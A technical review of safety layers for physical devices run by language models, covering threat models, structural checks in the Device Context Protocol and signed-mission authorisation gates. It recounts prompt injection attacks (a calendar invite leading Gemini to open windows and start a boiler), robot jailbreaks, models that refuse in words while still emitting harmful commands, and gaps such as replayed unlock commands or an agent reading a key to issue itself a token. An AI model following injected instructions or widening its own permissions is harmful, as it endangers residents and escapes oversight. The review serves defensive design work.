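# Safety layers for physical systems controlled by language models: structural checks, behavioural detectors and semantic guardrails

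## How a language model comes to operate a device, and how that goes wrong

A language model only outputs text, but software can send that text to a device such as a door lock or a robot arm. Safety layers are checks between the model and the device, meant to stop a hazardous command before the device carries it out.

Such systems are now ordinary household products. Amazon's assistant Alexa+ is free for all Prime members (Hively, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, 2026), and developers have had a smart-home toolkit for it since July 2026 (iClarified, *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+*, 2026). People who would rather run their own system can use Home Assistant, a home-automation program. Its help page *Model Context Protocol* explains how to let ChatGPT or Claude control the devices in a house and read their current state.

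### From a sentence to a moving part

An agent is a language model that plans in steps and acts by calling tools, which are operations that other software makes available to it. Suppose an agent controls a home's front-door lock, alarm siren and electric bedroom heater, and the resident says, "Warm the bedroom to 21 degrees."

The resident's request reaches the model inside a much longer text. The assistant's software adds standing instructions, the conversation so far, recent readings from the house and a list of available tools. If the resident has also asked about the day's appointments, the software adds calendar entries too. The model receives all of this as one continuous text, and nothing in it reliably distinguishes the resident's request from an instruction in a calendar entry.

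The model that proposes actions is called the planner, to distinguish it from any model that checks them. Here it answers with a tool call, a structured request that names an operation ("set temperature") and its parameters (the bedroom heater, 21, degrees Celsius). Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The MCP specification gives every tool a name and a schema, a formal description of the parameters it expects. It also describes tools as "model-controlled", so the planner can call one without anyone pressing a button. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs, but only recommends that a person be able to deny a call.

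The tool call goes to a gateway, a program that turns it into a message the device can read. One such gateway, Home Assistant, has a built-in interface for language models that offers only the devices its own conversation agent can reach, and no administrative tasks. Cheap devices often need a gateway because they have too little storage to run an MCP server themselves. Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, puts a minimal MCP server at roughly 80 to 120 kilobytes of compiled code, while low-cost smart-home hardware often has only 32 to 64 kilobytes of program storage.

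The heater's own controller, a small chip at the far end of the path, reads the message, compares the room's temperature with 21 degrees and switches on the current. The heating element is the actuator, the part of a device that changes the physical world. In the lock, the actuator is a motor. A temperature reading then goes back up the path to the planner, which can issue another call if the room is still cold.

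Robots follow the same path, but with more work between the instruction and the action. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation module that turns a plan for "clean the kitchen" into function calls, scripts or motor commands, and a feedback loop that lets the planner correct itself. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) points out that every step in the path can fail. The person's instruction may be ambiguous. The planner may follow an instruction from someone else, and the translation step may turn a vague plan into broader authority than the task needs. Even a valid command may reach the controller when executing it is unsafe.

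### Error, injection and harmful requests

A hazardous command can reach the gateway for three quite different reasons, and it may look exactly the same whichever of them produced it.

Sometimes the model makes a mistake without any attacker involved. In Yang's example, a person asks for a temperature of 72, meaning Fahrenheit, and the model sends 72 to a device that expects Celsius. Yang gives no figure for how often this happens. Models also invent operations that do not exist, and their output can change for no good reason. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a robot behaved differently when told "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "Grab the red ball off the table". In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI*, Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at Keysight Technologies, describes often getting different outputs from the same prompt and argues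 that this should not happen in safety-critical applications.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, an email that the home agent summarises might contain an instruction to unlock the front door. The attacker does not need access to the lock, the gateway or the network. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that once what a model reads can affect how it controls a device, material that was previously only content "can acquire physical authority". The instructions can also be in the robot's physical surroundings, such as on a printed sign that its camera reads.

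A user may also ask for something harmful, either out of malice or without thinking it through. Commercial models are trained to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get around that training. Jailbreaking a robot is harder in one respect than jailbreaking a chatbot, because the output has to be a working sequence of commands. Huang and colleagues report that older jailbreak techniques often failed on robots because the resulting plans contained logical errors or called functions that did not exist. They also describe a failure with no counterpart in chat, in which the model refuses in words but still produces the harmful commands, so a check that reads only the conversation would miss them.

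The distinction matters because a remedy for one source can be useless against another. A permission check does little to stop a resident who holds every permission, and a filter for injected text won't catch an error the model makes by confusing units. Liu and colleagues also cover tampering with the model itself, during training or distribution, so that a particular phrase or object later triggers bad behaviour. At the gateway, the resulting command would look like an ordinary error, even though somebody chose when it would occur.

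### A threat model of the whole path

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) examines how an attack travels from one end of such a system to the other. It models a ground robot, a nearby "edge" server that assembles the prompts and dispatches the commands, and a language model that runs in a provider's cloud. The paper draws one protective boundary around the server and another around the robot, and treats the cloud model as an untrusted source of advice outside both. It then uses STRIDE, a standard checklist of threats such as impersonation, tampering and denial of service, to analyse the six points where data passes between a protected part and something outside it.

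| Crossing | What passes | One thing that can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User and server | Instructions in, status reports out | A falsified report hides unsafe behaviour from the operator |
| Server and cloud model | The assembled prompt out, a plan back | A well-formed plan orders full speed in a confined space |
| External camera and server | Video of the workspace | Text in the camera's view reaches the model as an instruction |
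| Outside services | Maps, weather, reference entries | A false entry leads the model to drop obstacle avoidance |
| Server and robot | Commands out, status and sensor data back | An old command arrives again when it is no longer safe |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observations in | Misleading signs make a blocked route look clear |

Nagaraja and colleagues traced three attack chains across these crossings, each ending in unsafe movement. The shortest starts with a malicious instruction at the user interface and ends with the robot driving towards an obstacle or into a restricted area. The second starts with something placed in front of the external camera. The vision software describes the scene in words, which enter the prompt and allow the attack to affect the robot's planning. The third goes through an outside service that the cloud model consults on its own initiative. It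 is the hardest to investigate afterwards, because the exchange takes place on the provider's machines and the server has no record of it.

Their main finding is that no component between the user interface and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. The interface cannot assess what a sentence means, the prompt builder assembles whatever it receives, and the dispatcher forwards any correctly formatted plan. Safety therefore depends entirely on the cloud model's safety training, which malicious instructions are designed to defeat.

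The check is missing from a diagram that the three researchers drew, and a product with a good independent check would have a different diagram. They tested nothing on a physical robot, which they name as a next step, and they left out tampered models and groups of robots. However, they linked each chain to at least one published attack, and the attacks linked to the direct chain made real machines move in harmful ways.

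They also observe that hostile content in the agent's stored memory can shape later plans long after the attacker has gone. Because no component in the modelled system keeps tamper-evident logs, an operator could not establish after an accident whether the instruction, the plan, a sensor or the network had caused it. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026, and found the defences concentrated at the point of action, with comparatively few protecting long-term memory. They caution that counts of papers reflect what researchers find interesting, not how often anything happens.

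### Cases on real devices

In the best-documented case in a home, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that calendar invitations could lead Google's Gemini assistant to operate devices in a real apartment. After the user asked an everyday question about upcoming events, the assistant opened the windows, turned on the boiler and switched the lights. It used permissions it already had, without anyone breaking into the home system. The attacker needed to know only the user's email address in advance.

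The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios, including these three, all on their own accounts. They scored each by likelihood and impact, and rated ten as high risk or worse. They rated opening the windows as critical, partly because a burglar could climb in and partly because of the loss of privacy, and the boiler and the lights as high. The commands are equally simple, but the ratings differ because of what each command makes possible in the physical world.

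Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google treated it as a priority, though it called the techniques "theoretical" despite video recordings of them working. The company added more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers for injected instructions. The researchers estimated that a suitable set of defences would reduce the risk to medium for the windows and to low for the boiler and lights. They made this estimate by rescoring the skill, equipment and time an attacker would need, without repeating the attacks against the defended system. The defences they scored also differ slightly from the ones Google listed.

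The OECD recorded the case in its monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025). News coverage was calmer. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against. That assessment seems fair for 2025, though rarity is little reassurance when an attacker only needs to send a calendar invitation.

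The evidence on harmful requests comes from robots. Chepuri and Srivastava cite BadRobot, which gave language-model planners malicious physical requests and got harmful behaviour on real robot platforms, and RoboPAIR, which automated the search for prompts that work. Researchers staged these cases too, so they show that a prompt can make a robot move in harmful ways, but not how often people use prompts this way.

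### What a check has to know

For the designer of a safety layer, the origin of a command matters less than the information needed to recognise it as dangerous. That information varies considerably between hazards, and the home with the lock, the siren and the heater has examples of each kind.

Some hazards can be detected from the command alone. Setting a bedroom heater to 72 degrees Celsius is wrong in any context, and a fixed rule about the permitted range will stop it.

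Other failures depend on who gave the command. "Unlock the front door" is legitimate when the resident has just asked for it, but can let in a burglar when the instruction came from an email, and the tool calls can be identical in both cases. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a hospital robot ordered to take medicine to Station 101. Its camera reads a notice redirecting all packages to Station 103, and the robot takes the medicine there instead. A check for physical safety would not catch this mistake, because the robot hits nothing and breaks no speed limit.

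A third group, temporal hazards, arises from a sequence of commands or from an omission. *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025), a study of smart-home agents, examines chains of individually legitimate calls that together unlock a door at night or suppress an alarm. Residents routinely unlock the door, and they silence the siren when cooking sets it off, but silencing the siren and then unlocking the door at three in the morning can be dangerous. Omissions are harder to catch because they produce no command. If nobody turns off a heater, a check that runs only when a command arrives never runs.

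A command can also be dangerous because of the device's surroundings, which is called a contextual hazard. Turning on a heater is harmless unless someone has hung a wet towel over it, and neither the command nor its history contains any information about the towel. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is safe in open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. The Semiconductor Engineering article describes a 2022 incident in which a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger because the child's hand was still in the way when the robot made its move, a hazard that a check based only on the rules of chess would have missed.

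Finally, the device itself can fail. If the heater's switch sticks closed, the element keeps heating after a correct command to stop, and a camera may show nothing until the wall is scorched. Nagaraja and colleagues mention a robot that loses its wireless link and, without a fail-safe, may repeat its last action indefinitely. A device limit can help in such cases, where further checks on the planner's output cannot. It is a bound that the device's own controller or hardware enforces regardless of what the model commands.

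For hazards of this range, Yang proposes stacking three layers that work while the system runs. Structural checks are fixed tests of a single command's form, such as its type, range, unit or required permission. Behavioural detectors score patterns of commands against learned normal activity and are meant to catch what the structural checks let through. Semantic guardrails judge an action against the instruction, the scene and recent events, and are meant to catch what the detectors miss. In practice, later layers may not always catch what earlier ones miss, and the stack has no separate layer for the task a person approved or for the limits built into the device.

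## Structural checks on each command

Structural checks use no language model and no information about the room, so the same command under the same permissions always produces the same result. Yang published the Device Context Protocol (DCP) in May 2026, together with the proposal for three layers. DCP is a good worked example because the rules, the code and a test on commands from real language models are all public.

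In DCP, the gateway is a program that Yang calls the bridge, which runs on an ordinary computer. It looks like any other MCP server to the planner, and it sends short binary messages to the device over a cable, Bluetooth or a network. The same bridge can check commands for a lamp, a lock or a heater because everything specific to a device is in a separate file, the manifest.

### The manifest

A manifest lists the operations a device offers and the rules for calling them. In DCP's format, an entry for the bedroom heater could look like this:

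```
- name: set_temperature
  params:
    target: { type: float, unit: celsius, range: [5, 25] }
  capability: heater.write
  idempotent: true
  dry_run: true
```

The operation takes one parameter, the target temperature in degrees Celsius, which must be a number from 5 to 25. The session also needs the heater.write capability, a named permission. "Idempotent" means that repeating the call changes nothing further. Setting the heater to 21 degrees twice leaves it at 21, but asking twice for "two degrees warmer" would raise it by four. The planner can therefore use this line as a hint about whether a retry is safe. The last line means that the heater can respond to a trial version of the command without acting on it.

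Yang wants makers to define operations by their purpose, such as "set brightness to 50 percent", rather than as electrical instructions such as "write 128 to pin 5". This makes it easier to set the limits for the checks, because most people could choose a sensible range for a bedroom's temperature, but a safe range for pin 5 depends on what is wired to it.

The checks depend on what the device's maker writes in the file. Yang's paper describes a capability as part of every operation, but the draft specification that accompanies it lists the capability as optional, along with the range and, for most parameters, the unit. The project's guide for device makers, *Adding a new intent to your DCP device*, includes a troubleshooting entry for a model that keeps sending out-of-range values. The cause it gives is that the maker forgot to write a range.

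### One heater command, step by step

When the resident asks to warm the bedroom, the planner calls the operation with a target of 21. The session has a capability token, a short signed text containing the session's name, its capabilities and an expiry time. The signature is the first 16 bytes of HMAC-SHA256(secret, token text), a standard checksum that nobody can compute without the secret key. If someone adds a capability to the list, the signature no longer matches the text.

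The bridge repeats this calculation on every call and confirms that the token has not expired and that the list includes heater.write. The wording of a prompt does not affect these checks because the bridge never reads the prompt.

It then compares the call with the manifest. The operation exists, the target is a number, and 21 lies between 5 and 25, so the call passes. Small changes to the same call would make it fail:

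| Call | Why the bridge refuses it |
|---|---|
| Target of 72 | The number is above 25 |
| Target of "warm" | The parameter must be a number |
| Start "turbo" mode | The manifest lists no such operation |
| Target of 21, plus "ignore limits" | The manifest lists no such parameter |
| Target of 21, with a read-only token | The token does not include heater.write |
| Target of 21, with an old token | The token has expired |

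Before sending the real command, the planner can ask for a dry run. The bridge sends the same message with a different code at the front, and the heater replies with what it would do, such as heating the room from 17 to 21 degrees. *DCP recipes*, the project's collection of examples, includes a motor that can report where a move would end before the shaft turns.

Dry runs help a planner check its own plan, but they are a weak defence. Yang recommends them before irreversible operations such as unlocking a door, but the draft specification doesn't require the planner to request one, so a planner under an attacker's influence could skip it. Dry runs also depend on the maker's code. In the guide's example, the same function handles the dry run and the real command, and a single condition separates them. If the maker forgets that condition, the dry run turns the heater on.

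Once the call has passed, the bridge packs it into a binary message. A typical lamp command takes 19 bytes, compared with roughly 180 for the MCP equivalent. If other people can reach the channel, as on a shared cable or a public message server, the bridge and the device can also share a second key and sign every message. Signing is optional. Yang deliberately left out a flag showing whether a message should be signed, because an attacker could flip it and pass off an unsigned message as normal. Without the flag, someone has to configure both ends correctly by hand.

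A signature shows that a message came from a holder of the key, but not that the message is new. DCP messages carry a sequence number, but the draft specification doesn't require devices to refuse a number they have already seen. An attacker who recorded a signed unlock command could therefore probably send it again later. Nagaraja and colleagues list this threat for the link between server and robot. Matter, an industry standard for smart-home devices, handles this case better. In the example in Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Interaction Model and interaction types*, a controller first announces a timed request with a five-second limit, then sends the unlock command with a PIN. The extra exchange is meant to stop anyone from intercepting the command and replaying it when the owner is away.

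The heater can also check the message when it arrives. The Device Context Protocol guide advises makers to repeat the range check in the device's own program, so that a faulty bridge cannot push the hardware outside its safe range.

### The test with adversarial prompts

Yang tested the checks with a smart lamp that had three operations: setting the brightness, setting a text label and rebooting. The session had no permission to reboot. The test used five models from four Chinese vendors (DeepSeek V3, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM-4-32B and MiniMax M2.5). Each model received 60 adversarial prompts three times, for a total of 900 attempts.

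The prompts fell into six categories, with ten prompts in each: out-of-range numbers, confused units, wrong data types, nonexistent operations, operations the session did not have permission to perform, and prompt injection. For the injections, Yang adapted seven attack templates from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, and gave them goals such as rebooting the lamp or filling its label with kilobytes of text.

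The models produced 675 usable tool calls. Yang excluded attempts in which a model declined or replied in words, because there was no call to check, and dropped a sixth model that never produced a usable call.

Each recorded call then went through four validators, which accept or refuse calls. The first was DCP's real bridge, and the second used a plain MCP schema. The third followed a Duke University system for reading sensors, which Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) describe in *IoT-MCP* (DCP's author is a different Yang). The fourth used OpenAPI, a common format for describing web services, with explicit limits on numbers and text, plus a list of required permissions. A call counted as rejected if the validator refused it before anything reached the device.

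The clearest result was in the permissions category, where the models made 138 calls to reboot the lamp. DCP and OpenAPI rejected all of them, while plain MCP and IoT-MCP let them all through.

DCP rejected 125 of the 160 calls that resulted from prompt injection, or 78 percent. OpenAPI did equally well. The two MCP-based validators rejected two calls, and only because their schema for the reboot operation allowed no parameters.

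The 78 percent consists mostly of blocked label text rather than hijacked actions. In 153 of the 160 calls, the model copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label. In the other seven, it obeyed the attacker and called reboot. The missing permission stopped all seven reboots, and limits on label length and characters stopped 118 of the 153 texts. The remaining 35 calls would have stored injected text on a lamp.

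On a lamp, those 35 odd labels are mostly a nuisance unless an agent later reads them back, which puts the text in its prompt again. Nagaraja and colleagues warned about this kind of stored hostile content. The device's reference program only handles strings of up to 23 bytes, so many of the longer texts would probably have failed there anyway.

Yang added the limits on text after a first run with 295 calls, in which DCP rejected 30 percent of the injections and OpenAPI 50 percent. DCP did worse because its manifest had no field for the length or pattern of a text. Yang added both fields in twelve lines of code and ran the same calls again, and the two tied at 50 percent. One figure caption in the paper still has the older number. This is a good way to find gaps, but it also means that Yang fitted the defence to the kind of attack used in the final test. Different attacks could well reveal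 another missing field.

In the first run, DCP let every injected label through but still rejected 30 percent of the injection calls, so those rejections were presumably reboots. In the final test, reboots made up only about 4 percent. The share of injections that become real actions therefore seems to vary a lot with the prompts and the models. Yang left closed models such as Claude and Gemini for later work.

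For numerical values, DCP and OpenAPI both rejected only 11 percent of the calls in the out-of-range category and 6 percent of those in the unit category. Yang attributes these low rates to the models having already corrected most of the mistakes, which left little to reject. When told to set the lamp to 200, the models overwhelmingly sent 100, and when told to set it to "half", they sent 50.

That is plausible, but the study counted rejections, not errors, so the 6 percent doesn't measure how many wrong values got through. If a model had turned "half" into 0.5, DCP would have accepted the call because 0.5 is a legal number, and the lamp would have gone to half of one percent. Yang argues that showing the model the unit prevents mistakes, but the study couldn't test this because all four validators received the same recorded calls. Every prompt was adversarial, so the study also didn't measure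 how often the checks would block legitimate requests.

### Where the 100 percent comes from

The session did not have permission to reboot the lamp, so the bridge had to refuse every reboot call, whatever led the model to make it. Accepting one would have meant the bridge had a bug. This guarantee is useful because it holds for any model and any attack that does not tamper with the bridge. Of DCP's 263 rejections in the permission and injection categories, 145 came from this one missing permission.

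Permission checks move the difficulty to deciding which permissions to grant. A home agent that can never unlock the door is safe from injected unlock commands, but it also can't let in a guest. DCP would also have accepted the commands in Nassi and colleagues' calendar attack, because the assistant already had permission to issue them.

The project's door-lock example offers a partial answer. Unlocking requires a separate capability, lock.admin, and by default the bridge grants only permission to read the lock's state. To allow unlocking, the operator creates a token that lasts 300 seconds. This requires a person to act and limits the danger to five minutes at a time, but an injected unlock command that arrives within those five minutes still passes.

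The tie with OpenAPI is the more awkward result for DCP. OpenAPI is an old and ordinary format, yet it stopped exactly as much as DCP once it included the right limits and permissions, so the gain came from the constraints. Yang accepts this and argues that DCP's contribution is its small size, since a web service that follows an OpenAPI description needs far more memory than a cheap device has.

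This argument holds for the messages, whose size matters because the device has to read them, but it is weaker for the checks. The checks run in the bridge, on an ordinary computer with plenty of memory. A validator with OpenAPI's constraints could run on the same computer and send the device whatever format suits the device. Yang's own test ran the OpenAPI validator on the host.

Plain MCP has also moved closer to DCP since the test. According to its changelog, the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol lets tool schemas use any keyword of JSON Schema, the standard language for such descriptions, including keywords that set minimum and maximum values and text patterns. The specification of the same date also lets a server list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. The server must still refuse calls to unlisted tools, since a model may name an operation it was never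 offered. The score of 138 to 0 compares a schema with written permissions to one without them, and a careful developer could now build an MCP server that comes close to DCP's results on this test.

MCP also has a looser mechanism, in which a server can label a tool as read-only or destructive. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains that an application might approve read-only tools automatically and ask the user to confirm destructive ones. The labels are only hints, and the post's example of automatic approval applies to a server the user already trusts. This restriction matters because a dishonest server could label an unlock operation as read-only.

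### Commands that pass every check

Some dangerous commands are valid in form. The simplest example is a number given in the wrong unit. A DCP manifest declares the unit, but the planner's call contains only a number, so the bridge cannot tell which unit the planner meant. The draft specification treats the unit as free text that the bridge *may* show to the model. If the model ignores it, only the range check can catch the error.

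The range check is enough for the bedroom heater, because comfortable room temperatures in Fahrenheit are far above 25. But it can miss a unit error in an oven. Suppose the oven's range is 50 to 250 degrees Celsius and someone asks the agent to keep dinner warm at 200 degrees, meaning Fahrenheit. The model sends 200, the bridge accepts it as within range, and the oven heats to 200 degrees Celsius instead of about 93. A stricter design could require the planner to send the unit with the number. The bridge could then catch a mismatch, but only if the model gave the correct unit.

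The models' corrections to out-of-range numbers can also be unsafe. In Yang's test, a request for 200 percent brightness usually became 100 percent, the highest legal value. This is harmless for a lamp, but a model that treated a heater the same way would turn a nonsensical request into the maximum setting. A planner that receives a range error may also retry with the largest number the manifest allows. Both ends of a range therefore have to be safe for as long as the device might stay there, which a maker who thinks of the range as a filter for typing errors could easily miss.

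A DCP token has an expiry time but does not specify permitted hours, and the bridge applies the same rules to an unlock command at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. The bridge also checks each call separately, so it would miss a sequence such as silencing a siren and then unlocking a door. If a planner mistakenly switched the heater on and off a thousand times in an hour, the bridge would accept every call while the switch wore out.

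Some designers check a whole plan before any of it runs. In the forum thread *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*, the maintainer of URML, an open language for robot programs, argues that a limit on each call "catches the fifth action of a bad plan", whereas a check of the complete program refuses the plan. By the fifth action, the robot has already carried out four. Whole-plan checks suit robots that receive a program in advance, but they are harder to apply to a home agent that chooses each call after reading the result of the last one.

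### Trust in the bridge

DCP concentrates its security in the bridge. Devices don't verify tokens. They assume that every message comes from a bridge that has already authorised it. Yang acknowledges that this gives up defence in depth to keep devices cheap. Whoever controls the computer that runs the bridge controls every device behind it. If messages on the channel aren't signed, anyone who can write to the channel can also control those devices.

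The typical set-up makes this more pressing. According to the project's package page, *DCP* (2026), a user can add the bridge to the settings of a desktop assistant, which then starts it as a program on the same computer. Under the same instructions, the user keeps the secret key in an environment variable and creates tokens with a one-line command. An agent that can run commands on that computer might be able to read the key and issue itself a new token. Running the bridge on a separate machine, or at least under a separate user account, would prevent this but make installation less convenient.

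Tokens are also coarse, as Yang acknowledges. A token grants a set of capabilities but cannot restrict a session to particular parameters or a certain number of calls. If heater.write allows the agent to set 21 degrees for the evening, it also allows 25 degrees all night, unless the token expires first. A maker can split a permission into smaller ones, as in the door-lock example, but DCP has no mechanism for limiting rates. Tying a permission to one approved task, as signed missions for robots do, requires a separate check.

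DCP can't treat commands to several devices as a single operation either. Yang gives the example of turning off every light in the house and locking the front door. If the lights go off and the lock then fails to respond, the house is left dark and unlocked, and DCP has no mechanism for undoing the commands that succeeded. Yang calls this a real gap and defers a fix to version 0.4 or later. In November 2026 the latest release was still version 0.3.1, from May.

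*HACP* (Sun, 2026), a rival draft from the same month, covers some of these points. In the proposed protocol, an agent submits an ordered list of steps, and the server checks the form of every step before running any. Sun also recommends limiting how often a session may call each tool, and requires a log of every step. Each tool has a risk level from 0 (reading only) to 3 (irreversible or safety-critical), and the server refuses tools above the session's maximum.

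The default maximum is 2, though, and level 2 covers physical actuation. HACP's example of a level-2 tool sets an electrical line to 0 or 1, which might switch an indicator light or open a gas valve. HACP assigns the risk level to the tool regardless of what the line controls, a problem that DCP avoids by defining operations by their purpose. The HACP draft was one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, and it expired on 2 November 2026.

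### Other ways to connect devices

With IoT-MCP, the Duke system in Yang's comparison, Yang and colleagues wanted instead to show that a language model could reach small devices through MCP at all. Their MCP servers run on a local computer, and a connection server passes requests to the devices and holds them if a device briefly disconnects. The system supports 22 types of sensor and six families of microcontroller, the small chips that run such devices.

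It worked well for reading sensors. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, all 114 basic tasks succeeded in all ten repetitions, at an average of 205 milliseconds each, and harder or vaguer versions succeeded 99 percent of the time. Results were clearly worse with DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences in how models call tools and interpret parameters. So the form of a call depends on the model, and replacing the planner can change how many calls a structural check refuses.

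But the system they evaluated only reads sensors. They name the lack of actuators as a limitation and leave safety protocols to future work, so its score of zero in DCP's test is unsurprising. Yang does note that the project's public code includes a buzzer program that checks neither ranges nor permissions. Developers tend to extend sensor software to control actuators eventually, and they have to add the constraints at the same time.

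Yang's premise that MCP cannot run on small devices has also weakened. Espressif, which makes the ESP32 family of microcontrollers on which Yang tested DCP, provides the *ESP32 MCP C SDK* for running MCP on them. The SDK does not extend to smaller chips, but DCP is also large for those. Its code on the device takes 27.6 kilobytes of storage, well over the original target of 16, which leaves little room for anything else on a chip with 32 kilobytes.

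The Web of Things, from the web standards body W3C, gives devices a common description format. Yang sees it as complementary to DCP because it describes what a device is but does not fix one message format or add safety rules for language models. Yang plans a tool to convert Web of Things descriptions into DCP manifests. W3C published version 2.0 of the format as a first working draft, though Yang cites it as a finished standard. The current Recommendation is version 1.1, from December 2023, according to the status list on W3C's *Web of Things* page.

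Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, which went to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026, is closer to DCP's manifest. Its driver produces a reference file for each device that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor that restricts the speeds and angles of a heavy robot arm. Users can write the information for this file in plain language or let an agent interview them about their equipment. This is much easier than writing a manifest by hand, but somebody still has to know the right limit and remember to mention it.

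Matter takes the opposite approach to DCP on trust, with each device storing its own access list. Nordic Semiconductor's guide to the standard describes four levels of privilege, from viewing a device's state to administering it. A compromised controller can therefore do only what the lock's list allows. Yang objects that Matter depends on a fixed catalogue of device types and a costly certification process, so it suits a commercial lock better than a home-made one.

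The newest version also lets devices decline some commands. Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* describes thermostats that receive a suggestion with a time limit, check it against the user's preferences and recent manual changes, and give a reason if they decline it. Devices can also report their operating limits in a standard form, which could remove the need to copy them into a manifest by hand. Locks still rely on privileges and PINs. If the home's assistant has both, the lock will open whether the instruction came from the resident or was hidden in a calendar invitation.

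## Checking a command against the authorised task and the current state

A capability token specifies which operations a session may use, but not which job a person asked for. In Chepuri and Srivastava's example, the hospital robot follows the notice to Station 103, although the operator approved a delivery to Station 101. The robot's command is well formed, it has permission to drive, and the corridor is clear. Even if the notice is genuine, the operator should decide whether it changes the delivery.

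An authorisation gate uses fixed rules to compare each command with the task a person approved. Other fixed rules compare the command with the current state of the device and its surroundings, because the same command can be right at one moment and wrong at the next.

### The signed mission

AuthGuard-R, the gate that Chepuri and Srivastava published in September 2026, treats the planner purely as a source of proposals. Authority comes from a mission, a structured record that the operator signs before the robot moves. For the medicine delivery, the main fields would look roughly like this:

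| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Robot | This robot's identifier |
| Object | Package P1 |
| Regions | Pharmacy Desk A, the public corridor, Station 101 |
| Actions and tools | Driving, carrying, obstacle sensors |
| Expiry | 14:30 |

The record also holds conditions on the robot's state, a version number, a single-use number and numerical limits such as a maximum speed. The permitted tools don't include video recording, so the robot can't film, even if the planner requests a video to help verify the delivery.

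A language model may draft this record from the operator's sentence, but a program checks its format and the operator must confirm it. If the operator says "bring the package to the office", the system must ask which package and which office. The operator then digitally signs the whole record, and any later change invalidates the signature.

The planner's output can be a tool call, a piece of code or plain text, so a program first converts it into a standard form. This program must reject an unknown object, not substitute the nearest one. The gate then works through a fixed sequence:

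1. It verifies the operator's certificate and signature.
2. It confirms that the mission is well formed and has not expired.
3. It looks the mission up in a registry, so that nobody can reuse a completed or revoked one.
4. It compares the robot's identifier with the signed one.
5. It tests whether the action, object, places, numbers and current state all fall within the mission.
6. It checks that enough people have approved. Entering a restricted area, for example, may also require a supervisor.

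The gate rejects a command that fails any of the first five steps, and requests further approval for one that fails only the sixth. If the gate crashes, the robot must not fall back on the planner's raw output. A few emergency actions, such as stopping, can be authorised separately in advance.

### Where each value came from

Every value that reaches the planner also carries a provenance label recording where it entered the system. In Chepuri and Srivastava's example policy, an authenticated operator can create or change mission fields, and a trusted position estimate can update the robot's location. Text read by a camera, overheard speech and retrieved documents count only as observations. The planner's output can propose an action but cannot authorise it.

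"Station 103" is therefore labelled as coming from the camera. The destination field accepts only values from an operator or supervisor, so the gate rejects the new destination however sensible the planner's explanation sounds. The drawback is that if Station 101 really has closed, the medicine doesn't arrive until the operator signs a new version of the mission.

The labels apply to individual fields, not to a whole prompt. Since the model cannot reliably separate the parts of a prompt, software outside it has to assign the labels, and in the tests the surrounding program did this. Comparing the destination 103 with the signed 101 would be enough on its own to catch that change. The labels are probably more useful for values that may legitimately change during a task, such as a position or a door's state.

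### The condition for execution

Authorisation does not make an action physically safe. Station 101 may be the right destination while a patient is lying in the corridor. AuthGuard-R therefore needs a second, independent gate, and an action runs only if it passes both:

```
execute(a)  only if  a ∈ Π(s, t)  and  S(s, a) = 1
```

Here *a* is the proposed action, *s* the current state and *t* the time. Π(s, t) is the set of actions the signed mission allows in that state at that time, and S is a safety test that returns 1 for a safe action. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that if both gates apply their rules correctly to every action, then every action in the resulting sequence is authorised and safe under those rules.

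The first test of the two gates used eleven unauthorised actions designed to be physically safe. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven, as intended, and the two gates together rejected them all. Both configurations accepted the seven legitimate actions in the test, but seven is too few to estimate how often AuthGuard-R would block legitimate actions in ordinary use.

Chepuri and Srivastava then ran 240 live trials, 120 each with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen2.5 7B as planners. In 109 trials, 23 with Claude and 86 with Qwen, the planner followed an injected instruction and proposed an action outside its mission. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. They didn't credit the gate with the other 131 trials, because no unauthorised action reached it.

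The result resembles the lamp that could not reboot in Yang's test. The trials counted an action as a deviation if it broke the signed mission, and the gate is designed to reject such actions. The trials are useful evidence that the program works and that its decisions don't depend on how easily a planner is misled, but they are preliminary. Chepuri and Srivastava have yet to run the gate with a full robot simulator or a moving robot.

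The guarantee can fail even when the gate works correctly. In one case, a mission was meant to let the robot return to its base only when a trusted reading showed a low battery. The mission omitted the battery condition, so the gate accepted an unauthorised return. Chepuri and Srivastava then added the condition and replayed the action, and the gate rejected it. The count of 109 presumably includes that corrected result.

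A wrong estimate of the state does similar damage. If the robot's location software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the gate can approve a delivery to the wrong room.

### Approvals that go out of date

A correct approval can also become invalid before the movement is complete. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulated 30-tonne excavator. An operator approves a dumping site, then closes it while the excavator is swinging its load towards it.

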